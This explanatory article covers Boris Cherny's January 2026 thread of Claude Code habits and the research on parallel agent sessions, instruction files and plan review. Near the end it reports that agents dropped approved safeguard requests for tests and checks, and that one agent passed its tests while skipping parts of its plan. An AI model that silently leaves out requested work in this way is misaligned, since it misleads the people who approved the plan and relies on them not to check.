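# Boris Cherny's January 2026 thread on using Claude Code

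## The thread and how it was received

On 2 January 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at the AI company Anthropic, posted a thread on X listing thirteen habits from his daily use of the tool. Claude Code is a coding agent. It uses one of Anthropic's Claude language models to work on software in steps, reading files, editing them and running commands on the user's behalf until the model judges the task done. The thread spread within days, and many programmers took it as a template for working with agents generally.

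Cherny joined Anthropic in 2024 after nearly seven years at Meta. He became a principal engineer there and was responsible for Instagram's server architecture and code quality, according to Huxiu's *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny：Opus 5可连续运行数周，编程正在被解决* (2026). Most AI coding products at the time completed code or answered questions in a chat window, and they could suggest changes but rarely make them. Cherny removed most of the restrictions and let the model act in a real development environment. Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) describes the result as a side project that became so popular with engineers across the company that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Cherny whether he was forcing people to use it.

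In Claude Code, a session is one running conversation with the agent, with its own task and history, and a user can have several open at once. The code lives in a repository, a folder that holds a project's files and their recorded history, which teams usually manage with the program git. Each saved step in that history is a commit. To change the project, a person or agent normally bundles one or more commits into a pull request (PR), which colleagues can review before the changes are added. Context is the text the model can take into account at one time, namely the instructions, the conversation so far, and the files it has opened. It is measured in tokens, which are pieces of words, and Anthropic also charges for usage, or rations it, by the token. Because Claude Code sends the accumulated text back to the model with every request, a long session with big files open uses up an allowance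 much faster than a short one.

Programmers had a particular reason to be curious about Cherny's setup that week. On 27 December 2025 he had posted that in the previous thirty days he had landed 259 pull requests and 497 commits, adding 40,000 lines and removing 38,000. The developer Simon Willison (2025) copied the figures to his blog. Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.5, had written every line. Cherny averaged between eight and nine pull requests a day, weekends included, with roughly 150 added lines each. The code grew by only 2,000 lines overall, and the counts alone aren't enough to tell whether that reflects healthy rewriting or a lot of churn.

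By late January Cherny's pace had increased. He reported 22 pull requests on one day and 27 the day before, and said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across Anthropic. A company spokesperson told Nolan (2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their*) that the share was 70% to 90% company-wide and about 90% for Claude Code's own code, which puts Cherny at the high end even within Anthropic.

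### The thirteen habits

After numbers like those, readers might have expected an elaborate machine. Cherny opened by calling his setup "surprisingly vanilla", programmers' slang for using a product more or less as it comes. Claude Code works well out of the box, he wrote, and there is no one correct way to use it; the people on his own team all use it differently. Thirteen numbered posts followed, which the developer's blog Alpha Insights reproduces with comments. In brief, Cherny's habits are to:

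1. Run five sessions at once in numbered terminal tabs, with a notification when one needs input.
2. Run five to ten more on the web, and move work between browser and laptop.
3. Use Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, a setting for long reasoning before the model acts, for everything.
4. Share one CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that every session loads, and add to it whenever Claude errs.
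5. Tag Claude on colleagues' pull requests so that lessons from code review go into that file.
6. Start most sessions in plan mode, where Claude proposes and does not edit, until the plan is good.
7. Save often-repeated prompts as slash commands, which a user or Claude can call by a short name.
8. Give recurring jobs, such as simplifying finished code, to subagents: helper agents with a narrow task.
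9. Tidy the code's formatting with a hook, a program that runs automatically after Claude edits.
10. Approve safe commands in advance and leave the other permission prompts switched on.
11. Let Claude use the team's other tools, including Slack, the database BigQuery and the error tracker Sentry.
12. On very long tasks, have a background agent or a hook check the work, or use a plugin that keeps Claude going.
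13. Give Claude a way to verify its own work, "probably the most important thing" of all.

Eight of the thirteen tips (4, 5 and 7 to 12) involve a file, setting or add-on that somebody on the team had to write or install, although Cherny called his setup "vanilla". A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, found it ironic that the creator of a tool should boast of not customizing it. Another replied that he had no need to, because he had made his preferences the default. The mirror site frontpage carries that discussion, which had drawn 568 points. Nick Liu, an engineer at Meta who tried most of the tips, noted in *What I Learned from How Claude Code's Creator Uses Claude Code* that Cherny knows what the tool can do without being told, and that other people may need more scaffolding. The arguments for a vanilla setup were practical. One Hacker News user, who maintains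 an application with advanced settings, said that many of its bug reports come from people who changed those settings without reading the instructions. Liu had also seen people spend more time configuring a coding assistant than coding with it.

### Praise, press and imitation

The thread drew considerable enthusiasm on X, and VentureBeat collected much of it about a week later. Jeff Tang, whom the outlet described as a prominent voice among developers, wrote that anyone not reading these practices straight from the creator was "behind as a programmer". Kyle McNease thought Anthropic might be facing its "ChatGPT moment". Aakash Gupta, who works in product management, summarized the habit of updating CLAUDE.md as "Every mistake becomes a rule." One user who had adopted the setup said it felt less like ordinary coding than like StarCraft, a strategy game in which the player commands many units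 at once.

The VentureBeat article around these quotations claimed more than Cherny had. It called the thread a "viral manifesto on the future of software development" and said the workflow gives one person the output of a small engineering department. Cherny made no forecast about the profession and no comparison to a department. The only gain he quantified was a two- to threefold improvement in the quality of the result when Claude can check its own work. The article ended with tools that "multiply human output by a factor of five", but the thread has no such figure. It also described one of the five sessions running tests while another reworked old code and a third drafted documentation. Cherny's post on the five sessions didn't say what each one did, and someone on Hacker News asked what he was actually doing with all those terminals. Slashdot's *Creator of Claude Code Reveals His Workflow*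 repeated the story but replaced the small department with "an entire engineering team".

InfoQ's *Inside the Development Workflow of Claude Code's Creator* is a much better guide to what Cherny said. It goes through the habits in order and adds clarifications from the replies on X, including that Cherny abandons 10 to 20% of his sessions because they run into something unexpected. That detail deserved more attention than it got, and VentureBeat's article omits it. It matters to anyone copying the setup because they have to notice when a session is failing, and Cherny, who built the tool, is presumably quicker to notice than most.

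Guides followed almost at once. By 7 January Muhammad Ghifary (2026) had turned the thread into study notes, reasoning that many of the patterns apply equally well to other companies' agents. Push to Prod's *How the Creator of Claude Code Actually Uses Claude Code*, by a developer who had met and questioned Cherny, went through all thirteen habits and added the author's own variations. Daniel An, in *How Boris Uses Claude Code*, packaged the advice as a text file that Claude Code can load. The user installs it with one command and then types /boris in any session. An reported 529 installs, a modest number given the attention the thread had received. The file holds 53 tips, and the copy on skills.sh's *Boris Cherny's Claude Code Workflow Tips* credits Cherny as the source, so by then the thirteen had become part of a much longer, ongoing collection.

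### Who pays for the tokens

The first complaint on Hacker News was about money. "Must be nice", one user wrote, to have tokens without a quota, and another replied that Anthropic's employees have no usage limits. Several commenters wanted to know what ten to fifteen sessions on the most expensive model cost, but Cherny did not say. Outside Anthropic, one Slashdot reader used up a subscription's allowance in two hours, after ten or twelve prompts, by running a single Opus 4.5 session on a simple script. According to Latent Space's *Claude Code*, the average user spent $6 a day on the tool in 2025, while some engineers inside Anthropic had apparently spent more than $1,000 in one day.

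Other users answered that a flat-rate plan covers a lot of work. One Hacker News commenter had used the $200-a-month plan to port an algebra program from the 1980s, working in eight tabs at a time, and regularly hit the usage limit but got a lot done first. This is a reasonable reply, but Thorsten Ball, who has a commercial interest because he works on a competing agent, Amp, regards the $200 plan as heavily subsidized. If he is right, the affordability of Cherny's habits depends on a price that Anthropic can change. Allen Pike made a related complaint about OpenAI in *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*. OpenAI engineers had said that throwing away an agent's failed attempts costs next to nothing, which Pike observed is true if your tokens are free.

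Cherny gave his own answer at a conference in Aspen in June 2026. The Executive Brief's *Boris Cherny says compare Claude Code to engineers, not $20 subscriptions* reported his argument that companies should compare the cost of Claude Code with the cost of engineers, where many were comparing it with a $20 subscription. Next to a salary, $200 a month is trivial. But the comparison assumes that tokens turn into useful work at a reasonable rate, and they don't always. One Hacker News user described a colleague who gives every ticket to several Opus sessions in parallel, without a plan, and uses about $1,000 of credit a day, yet is among the worst performers on the team. This is a single anecdote from an anonymous account, but it illustrates how a company can spend a lot on tokens and get little useful work.

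The Alpha Insights writer, who works on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory and keeps one terminal per project, judged that the setup was tuned for a well-resourced team with unlimited computing power, but still endorsed shared instructions and self-checking without reservation. That conclusion seems sensible, since the cost objection applies most strongly to the first three habits, while writing down a project's rules or approving a test command in advance costs almost nothing.

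### Who reads the code

Commenters on Hacker News also worried that nobody could be reviewing all this. They were working with a figure of 50 to 100 pull requests a week, and one calculated that the upper end means one every 24 minutes of working time. (Cherny's December figures give about 60 a week, or one every 40 minutes.) The most concrete objection came from a user at a large technology company who had reviewed about 400 pull requests in 2025, more than anyone else on a team of fifteen, and said this had taken "an extreme amount of time". The entire team had barely produced 3,500 that year. At his December rate, Cherny alone would produce about 3,150 a year.

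Some of the replies narrow the gap. One commenter recalled Cherny or a colleague saying that most of the pull requests are small, and another had landed 250 in two and a half months as an intern at Facebook, without AI. Cherny was about two and a half times as fast as that intern, which is impressive but plausible. Others questioned whether a person needs to read everything. A heavy user of Claude Code described having subagents check each change and send it back until it passes. He still reviews the change himself after that, but he reads a later and cleaner draft.

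That moves the load but doesn't remove it. One user who had adopted parts of Cherny's setup and ran three to five sessions in parallel still combed through every pull request and called this "definitely the bottleneck". Another, who ran several sessions on a web application, got features faster but had no time to look at what the agents had done and ended up with "sub-par code". Willison later noted that the Claude Code team at Anthropic still reviews critical changes by hand but relies more and more on automated review for the "outer layers" of the product. The sceptics were therefore partly right, because people do stop reading some of the code at this volume. Whether that is reckless depends on how good the automated checks are, and none of the commenters had evidence on that.

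### The seller's recommendation

Cherny runs the product he was recommending. One reader on Slashdot wrote "This is a commercial" and dismissed Tang and McNease as "two unknown shills". On Hacker News, a commenter pointed out that Cherny could hardly say that the tool was an annoying way to work and probably slowed him down. Several people accused Anthropic of flooding social media with disguised promotion. Their only evidence was the number of similar posts, and one user replied that he knew dozens of enthusiasts in Tokyo with no connection to the company.

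The argument is stronger when it is about the product. If a whole team builds Claude Code with Claude Code, and the method is as good as Cherny claims, the program should be excellent. But commenters complained that its display had flickered for nine months and that its public tracker had some 5,000 issues. Others found it faster and more stable than a year earlier, and the issue count is weaker evidence than it seems, since a popular tool gets more complaints. Huxiu's *Anthropic Claude Code负责人* (2026) summarizes a May 2026 interview in which Cherny, again an interested party, said that code output per engineer at Anthropic had risen by about 250% with no loss of quality.

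Cherny's conflict of interest is a reason to check the habits he recommends, and most are easy to check. Liu tried several on his own projects. He found that three parallel sessions worked when the tasks were independent but failed when the tasks overlapped or Claude kept asking questions. Starting with a plan noticeably improved the results of the first attempt. Letting Claude test its own work helped most, though the gain was not two- to threefold on every task.

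## Many sessions at once, on the largest model

Liu ran three sessions at once, fewer than Cherny, who runs five in terminal tabs and five to ten on the web. Because of the notifications, Cherny doesn't have to watch the tabs. He starts some sessions from his phone and checks on them later. According to InfoQ, he types an ampersand to send a task from the terminal to the web and uses the --teleport option to move sessions between the two.

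Each of the five local sessions has its own copy of the repository, called a checkout. Without separate copies, two agents would edit the same files in the same folder, and one agent's tests could fail because of the other's half-finished change. Cherny prefers full copies to Git worktrees, a lighter option that would also have worked. A worktree is an extra folder that shares one recorded history with the original. Branches, which are separate lines of commits, wouldn't be enough on their own because a folder can only show one branch at a time.

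Separate copies only postpone some conflicts. If two agents rewrite the same function, both can finish without trouble, but their changes conflict when somebody merges the two pull requests. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed a developer who had spent more time reconciling overlapping work than doing the tasks one after another would have taken.

Cherny abandons 10 to 20% of his sessions, or between one and three when he has ten to fifteen open. A separate copy of the code lets him discard the agent's changes without affecting anything else, but he can't recover the time he spent on the session.

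These parallel sessions differ from subagents. Cherny starts each session himself, answers Claude's questions and decides whether the result is good enough. A subagent gets its task from another agent and reports back to it, so the user may never read what the subagent did. A session that starts four subagents is still one session for Cherny to supervise.

### Why the slower model can be faster

Cherny used Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's largest model, for all his coding. He conceded that it is slower than Sonnet, the company's mid-sized model, and extended thinking adds to the delay. But he argued that Opus is "almost always faster" in the end because it needs less steering and is better at using tools. The user has to explain mistakes and send work back less often, and the model should take fewer unnecessary steps, such as opening the wrong files or running commands that fail.

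The argument also assumes that the larger model saves more time by taking fewer steps than it loses by being slower on each one. That should hold for a task the smaller model would get wrong several times, but it fails for one that either model would get right at once, such as renaming a variable. Cherny published no timings, so "almost always" rests on his own experience, with codebases he described as "pretty simple" in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*. He also said there that the model still makes mistakes on the large, complicated codebases that some customers have. A smaller model should do comparatively well on simple code, so Opus may have a bigger advantage on complicated code, though its users will also have more corrections to make there.

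The argument for the largest model is much stronger when a user runs several sessions. Someone with ten sessions can work on the other nine while a slow model finishes, instead of waiting as they would with only one, so the slowness wastes little of their time. But every correction still takes a few minutes of their attention, which they can't get more of.

### How many sessions one person can supervise

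Suppose a session runs alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention while the user reads the result and sets the next task. The user can keep (20 + 4) / 4 = 6 sessions busy and finish 15 tasks an hour. If each session needs 10 minutes of attention instead, the user can keep only (20 + 10) / 10 = 3 sessions busy and finish 6 tasks an hour.

Now suppose a smaller model needs 10 minutes of running time for the same task, but also needs three corrections, each taking 4 minutes of the user's attention, before the final 4-minute check. The user spends 16 minutes on every task and can't keep even two sessions busy. These figures are invented to show how running time and attention together determine how many sessions one user can keep busy.

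| Case | Runs alone (min) | Attention (min) | One task, start to finish (min) | Sessions kept busy | Tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, short review | 20 | 4 | 24 | 6 | 15 |
| Larger model, long review | 20 | 10 | 30 | 3 | 6 |
| Smaller model, no corrections | 10 | 4 | 14 | 3.5 | 15 |
| Smaller model, one correction | 10 | 8 | 18 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| Smaller model, three corrections | 10 | 16 | 26 | 1.6 | 3.75 |

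For somebody working in a single window, the larger model takes 24 minutes, just two fewer than the smaller model with three corrections. With one correction, the smaller model is six minutes faster than the larger one. But for somebody with enough sessions to fill all their time, that single correction halves the number of tasks they finish. So the best model for a task can depend on how many other sessions are open. The table also suggests that Cherny went too far in using Opus for everything, because when the smaller model needs no corrections, the user finishes just as many tasks with fewer sessions.

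The formula comes from research on supervising robots. In the early 2000s, Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* named the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once "fan-out". To calculate it, they added the time a robot can work before it needs attention to the effort of attending to it, then divided the sum by that effort. Researchers still use a version of the measure. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone supervision, used one to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones.

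Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea with simulated robots that searched a maze. All the robots had the same controls but differed in intelligence. Users kept an average of about 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at obstacles, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a way around them. In a maze with fewer obstacles, the average for the planning robots rose to 9.1. The effort per interaction hardly changed, so the gain came from the robots working longer on their own. This supports Cherny's general argument, though it doesn't show that Opus has the same advantage over Sonnet.

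A high fan-out is not always a good sign, however. Olsen and Goodrich pointed out that simply slowing a robot down increases the time it works unattended. A slow language model will likewise let a user fill more tabs without getting more done.

The simple formula also tends to overestimate how many sessions a user can handle, because each session takes more attention as others are added. Olsen and Wood expected users with more robots to take longer to work out which one needed attention and to recall what it was doing. If remembering a half-forgotten session adds 2 minutes to the 4 in the example, the answer drops from 6 sessions to about 4.3. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added the time that drones spend waiting, either in a queue or because the operator hasn't noticed that they need help. This cut the predicted number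 of drones per operator by up to 67%, and by 36% even in a highly automated system where operators only handled exceptions. The paper also cited studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time did significantly worse, and six sessions in the example would keep the user busy 100% of the time. A waiting coding session is much less dangerous than a waiting drone, so Cherny can tolerate a longer queue, although sessions get no work done while they wait.

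### Open tabs and working agents

If all of Cherny's ten to fifteen sessions were busy and each needed 4 minutes of attention at a time, each would have to run unattended for 36 to 56 minutes between check-ins. That seems unlikely to be typical. At his December rate of eight or nine pull requests a day, an eight-hour day leaves almost an hour for each one. Either a typical pull request takes far more than 4 minutes of attention, or many of the sessions are idle, abandoned or doing work that never becomes a pull request. The number of open tabs is therefore a poor measure of how many agents are working.

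METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, has better evidence of this from its analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. The heaviest user often had more than ten terminal sessions open, but averaged only about 2.3 main agents active at once, or 2.7 including subagents. His colleagues averaged between 1.05 and 1.5 main agents. The heaviest user wrote detailed plans and verification instructions at the start, which sometimes let an agent run for one to three hours while he opened other sessions.

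Staff who ran more agents saved more time. METR estimated that the heaviest user completed his Claude Code tasks 11.6 times as fast as an experienced engineer would have without AI, compared with 2.1 times for the colleague who ran the fewest agents. But the times without AI were a language model's estimates, which were usually higher than people's own. The staff also used agents for work they would otherwise have skipped. METR treats the results as a soft upper bound on the real gain and doesn't claim that running more agents caused the savings.

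Long and colleagues found similar habits in June 2026, when they interviewed 14 experienced developers and researchers at their own research organization. Eight of the 14 usually worked with three sessions at once. Participants' maximums ranged from three to eight, except for one who described sending small, isolated issues to 20 sessions in the cloud. Participants mainly opened another session to fill time while waiting for the first. All 14 described a strain on their attention. One couldn't remember what they had told the agent in another window, and others came back to find an agent had been waiting for an answer to a question they hadn't seen. Cherny's notifications address that last problem, although one interviewee occasionally missed alerts while absorbed in another session.

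To reduce this burden, Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot, a dashboard that helps plan which tasks can run together and shows which agents have finished, failed or stopped to ask something. They tested it in August with 16 developers, most of them fairly new to running parallel sessions. Each developer worked on two small projects for 20 minutes each, one with the dashboard and one without. Each project had six tickets (small programming tasks). Participants completed 0.445 tickets a minute with the dashboard, 63% more than the 0.272 they completed without it. They also ran more agents at their busiest moment, an average of 3.25 with the dashboard and 2.31 without.

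They rated their ability to notice when an agent needed them 6.2 out of 7 with the dashboard and 3.6 without. But their sense of control rose only from 3.9 to 4.3, and neither this change nor the change in how well they thought they had redirected an agent was statistically significant. A group of 16 is too small to rule out a modest improvement, but the interviews suggest why any improvement might be small. Several participants felt that the dashboard now did the checking that used to help them keep track of the code, and one said they ended up "not thinking as hard".

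Participants could run several agents in both conditions, so the 63% doesn't measure what parallel sessions add. They also didn't have to review or merge code, which is where Cherny's critics expected the bottleneck. They might have finished tickets faster but with more bugs, or with code that nobody understood. Twenty minutes is also too short to test whether people can return to a session they left hours ago. And 14 of the 16 finished all six tickets with the dashboard, so the test couldn't show how many more they might have finished.

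### What a stopwatch misses

METR has also tried to measure directly whether AI makes programmers faster. In its first trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The trial predates both Opus 4.5 and the way Cherny works, so it doesn't settle the matter, though critics of coding agents often want such a result to.

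The follow-up began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less. Both confidence intervals included no change. METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because the people and tasks likely to benefit most were missing. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks a speedup is likely, and probably larger than its estimates.

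The trial had another weakness that matters more for Cherny's method. Developers had to record the time they spent on each task, which some found hard because they worked on something else while the agent ran. In the earlier example, a session takes 24 minutes from start to finish but only 4 minutes of the user's time. If the task would take 20 minutes by hand, a developer could report a 20% slowdown or a fivefold speedup, depending on which time they recorded. METR concluded in its transcript analysis that trials of one task at a time may understate what AI can do, and suggested letting participants work on several at once. Without such a trial, there is no good measurement of how much ten parallel sessions help.

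### When Claude writes the prompts

By June 2026 Cherny had largely moved on from the practice he described in January. Osmani's *Loop Engineering* (2026) quoted him as saying that he no longer prompts Claude and that "My job is to write loops". A loop here is a small system that finds work, gives it to agents, checks the results and decides what to do next. Huxiu's *Claude Code之父谈Loop工程* (2026) described a loop that checks a pull request every 20 minutes and fixes problems with its automated tests. It stops when the request is ready to merge, or after failing three times to fix the same problem. The article objected to headlines about the end of prompting, since somebody still has to write the prompt inside the loop. That is right, but the person now writes it once instead of prompting again after every answer.

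At the Aspen conference that month, Cherny said he had managed a few hundred agents that morning and that on some days the number was in the thousands or tens of thousands (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic’s Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code*). These figures aren't comparable with January's ten to fifteen sessions, because they include subagents that other Claudes start and prompt. Nobody supervises 10,000 sessions the way Cherny supervised his sessions in January, since an eight-hour day would leave less than three seconds for each.

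Human attention is still the limit, but it now goes to loops and finished pull requests. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’* that teams of Claude instances now review Anthropic's pull requests and that a human still approves them. If each approval takes 10 minutes, one person can give 48 in an eight-hour day, however many agents did the work. Once that person's day is full, adding agents helps only if each approval takes less time or the extra agents improve the work before a person sees it.

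The case for the largest model changes more. In January, it mainly saved Cherny from making corrections. When an automated check sends bad work back, a correction uses tokens and computing time but no human attention, so a cheaper model that needs three attempts may be the better choice. Claude Code's /goal command, which keeps an agent working until it meets a stated condition, already uses a small model to judge whether it has, according to Huxiu's article. The case for a large model is still strong when the check might miss mistakes, because no person is reading the session and a missed mistake may go straight into the next step. Cost also matters more. Osmani thought loops might be the future of coding agents but remained sceptical, and warned that their token use can vary wildly.

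Cherny's best example is Bun, a program for running JavaScript, which its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude rewrite in a different programming language. Lichtenberg reported Cherny's claim that this took six days and would have taken a team of engineers about a year. Huxiu's *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny* (2026), on a talk he gave later that summer, gives eleven days for what appears to be the same project, started from a single prompt. Either would be remarkable, but a rewrite suits unattended agents unusually well because they can compare the new program with the old one. Lichtenberg also noted that Sumner knows Bun better than anyone else, and few people who copy Cherny's loops will be as well placed to notice the agents' mistakes.

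## Shared instructions, plans and reusable commands

In January 2026, a new Claude Code session started without the conversation from the last one, so a user might have to spend a few minutes repeating a correction from the day before. To avoid this, Cherny's team wrote corrections down in its shared CLAUDE.md.

Many of the rules come from code review. When Cherny sees a preventable mistake in a colleague's pull request, he tags @.claude in a comment and asks it to add the lesson to CLAUDE.md. The tag starts Claude through a GitHub add-on, and Claude adds the rule to the same pull request. Once the team merges the pull request, Claude loads the rule in every session that starts from an up-to-date copy of the repository. Cherny called this his team's version of "Compounding Engineering", an idea he credited to Dan Shipper.

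The file also holds style conventions, design guidelines and a pull request template, according to InfoQ. In January it was about 2,500 tokens long, or perhaps 1,900 English words. People were adding to it several times a week, but in a February interview transcribed by Versolexis, Cherny still put it at "maybe a couple thousand tokens", so presumably rules were also being removed. Cherny's personal CLAUDE.md, which applies only to his own sessions, had two lines. One tells Claude to set each pull request to merge as soon as a colleague approves it, and the other tells Claude to post it in the channel where colleagues approve pull requests.

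Pruning matters because rules accumulate and start to contradict each other. When Anthropic's staff read transcripts of their own sessions, they found single requests that contained both an instruction to leave documentation "as appropriate" and an instruction not to add comments. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted but had to think harder, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026).

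### What Claude can ignore

CLAUDE.md is advice that Claude usually follows, but the model can overlook a rule or give more weight to another instruction. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) describes the belief that an instruction in a project file constrains an agent as the most persistent error in current practice. Cherny's other reusable tools differ from CLAUDE.md in when they act and how much they leave to the model.

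| Tool | When it acts | What it does | Can the model ignore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md | At the start of every session | Adds standing instructions to the context | Yes |
| Slash command | When the user or Claude calls it | Inserts a saved prompt | Yes, apart from any shell commands built into it |
| Hook | At a fixed point, automatically | Runs a program | No |
| Subagent | When another agent starts it | Does a narrow job in a separate context and reports back | It can ignore its instructions, as any agent can |

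Cherny and Claude use the slash command /commit-push-pr dozens of times a day. It saves finished work as a commit, uploads it and opens a pull request. Its prompt is a text file in .claude/commands/ and includes a few shell commands that collect the list of changed files and some other details in advance, so the model doesn't have to request them and wait before it begins. The model still writes the commit message, and it could in principle skip a step.

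The formatting hook runs automatically after Claude uses a tool that writes or edits files, so it doesn't depend on the model choosing to run it. Its configuration sets this trigger with the PostToolUse event and a filter for those tools. The hook runs the command "bun run format", which tidies the layout of the code. Cherny wrote that Claude's formatting is usually good and that the hook handles "the last 10%", which might otherwise fail the automated checks on the pull request. The command ends with "|| true", which makes the shell report success even if the formatter crashes, so the hook doesn't guarantee tidy code.

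The instruction to run the formatter could go in CLAUDE.md instead, but it would take up context in every session, and Claude would sometimes forget it. A hook is better for anything a program can do without judgement, but it can't make Claude follow a design guideline that no program can check.

Subagents are useful because they can work in a separate context. Cherny's code-simplifier goes over the code after Claude has finished, and the reading it does for that job doesn't fill up the main session. This separation is no longer automatic, and Soldani warns that a carelessly created subagent can inherit the conversation it was supposed to judge independently.

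The team keeps most of its shared setup in git next to the code. This includes the slash commands, the list of commands Claude may run without asking (in .claude/settings.json), and the configuration for connecting to Slack (in .mcp.json). MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect agents to other programs. A new colleague who copies the repository gets the same setup, and the team can review or undo changes to it as they would changes to the code.

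### Do written rules stop repeated mistakes?

In principle, a researcher could easily test this by recording a mistake, adding a rule against it and counting how often the mistake comes back. The studies published in 2026 instead compared agents with and without an instruction file, and mostly measured whether the agents solved their tasks.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 Python repositories whose developers had written such a file. (AGENTS.md is the name many other agents use for it.) Each agent tried every task without a file, with the developers' file and with an AI-generated one. The developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21), and Claude Code was the only agent they didn't help. The generated files lowered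 the success rate by 2 points, which could also be chance, and raised costs by 23%. The developers' files raised costs by up to 19%; for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, the average cost of a task rose from $1.15 to $1.30.

The agents did follow the instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task; otherwise they almost never used it. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the higher cost. Most of the files contained an overview of the repository, which was the least useful part because it didn't help agents find the relevant code any sooner. Cherny's method falls between the two kinds of file, because a person notices the mistake but Claude can write the rule.

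*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect on correctness. The study covered 288 scored runs of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 17 tasks from three repositories. Claude Code succeeded in 53% of attempts without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex went from 59% to 57%. The evidence is limited because, by Khatri's own calculation, reliably detecting a 10-point improvement would require at least 120 tasks.

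In one near miss, the agent built the whole optimization the task required but introduced a bug. In another, the agent renewed a login only after it had failed, although the task called for renewing it beforehand. Khatri judged that no fact in an instruction file would have prevented failures like these, because the agents lacked skill, not information.

One file did change how Claude worked. The developers of opshin, a compiler, had included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt. With it in the prompt, Claude still ran the suite 2.44 times on average, but an attempt took about 34 minutes, down from 45. Khatri noticed this pattern only after the fact, in five tasks, and Codex got no faster. Still, this is the closest these studies come to testing Cherny's claim, because the rule was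 about one specific, time-consuming mistake.

Lulla and colleagues (2026), whose study Khatri summarizes, found that agents from the Codex family finished sooner and produced fewer tokens when they had an instruction file. This seems to contradict the higher costs that Gloaguen and colleagues measured. The files' contents may explain part of the difference, since a warning about a slow test suite saves time, while an instruction to test more thoroughly takes more time. Khatri suspects that both results have more to do with how the file reaches the model than with any change in the agent's ability.

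These results are more about solving tasks than following a team's conventions. Gloaguen and colleagues counted a task as solved if the code passed the tests, and so did Khatri. Passing tests doesn't show whether Claude used the team's template for pull requests or put a new function where colleagues would look for it, and much of Anthropic's file covers conventions like these. Gloaguen and colleagues consider the files useful for specifying unusual coding practices. A description of the folders probably isn't worth including, but a team's conventions probably are if agents follow them as readily as they used uv, because the extra 15 cents per task is less than the cost of one reviewer's comment.

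### Agreeing on a plan first

CLAUDE.md holds instructions that apply to many tasks, and Cherny uses plan mode for the task at hand. He presses Shift+Tab twice to switch it on, then describes the pull request he wants. Claude reads the code and proposes changes, and the two discuss the plan until Cherny likes it. He then switches to a mode that accepts Claude's edits automatically, and Claude can usually finish the job in one attempt.

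Cherny said in February that he started about 80% of his sessions in plan mode. While Claude drafted one plan, he moved to the next tab and started another. A user can correct a wrong assumption in a plan with one sentence, but after the coding it may be spread over a dozen files. Planning also puts most of the user's attention at the start of a session, so the agent can then run longer on its own. Cherny wrote the feature in about 30 minutes one Sunday night, after noticing that users were already asking Claude to plan without coding. He said it only adds a sentence to the prompt like "Please don't code."

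A plan can help a weak model a lot. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on 500 real software issues inside Claude Code. It solved 42.8% with no plan, 48.2% when it first wrote its own and 57.8% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the plan. With plans from the larger Opus 4.5, it solved slightly fewer (54.2% to 56.0%), perhaps because those plans left more unstated than a small model could work out.

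The 15-point gain isn't a good guide to what Cherny gets from planning. He used the same large model to plan and to code, so the 5.4-point gain from the small model's own plans is the closer comparison. The planner could also spend up to 500 steps exploring the code before the small model began its own 100, and a strong model that has explored an issue for that long may have solved most of it in the plan. No human read any of these plans, although Cherny's method depends on someone reading them.

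In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) studied people reading plans. They built Waypoint, a plan-review tool in which the agent must list its assumptions and state how it will check each phase, and the developer can comment on any line. Sixteen developers each planned two features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with the built-in plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. The agents then carried out all 32 plans without help.

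Reviewing and revising took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 with the built-in modes. Developers used the extra time to make more requests: 20 about tests and evidence, compared with 6 in the built-in modes, and 15 about how the software should behave, compared with 7. Agents also carried out approved requests more often, completing 31 of the 33 that the researchers could trace from Waypoint plans and 11 of the 18 from the built-in modes.

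That second figure is a problem for Cherny's sequence, because anyone who approves a plan and then accepts every edit relies on the agent to follow the plan. Cherny said in February that with the newest models Claude "does the thing exactly right almost every time". In this study, which used models released after he said that, agents using the built-in modes dropped 7 of 18 approved requests. Six of the seven concerned tests, final checks or working in small steps, so the agents mostly built the features but left out safeguards the developers had asked for. The numbers are small and the two sets of requests differed, so the gap between the tools may be smaller than it looks.

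Planning made no difference to the ticket test results. All 32 implementations with a plan passed, and so did the 16 without one. But the tests missed so much that one agent passed them all despite skipping the web and mobile parts of its plan. The case for planning a feature of this size therefore depends on requirements the tests don't cover, such as one developer's request that deleted bookmarks stay recoverable for 30 days.

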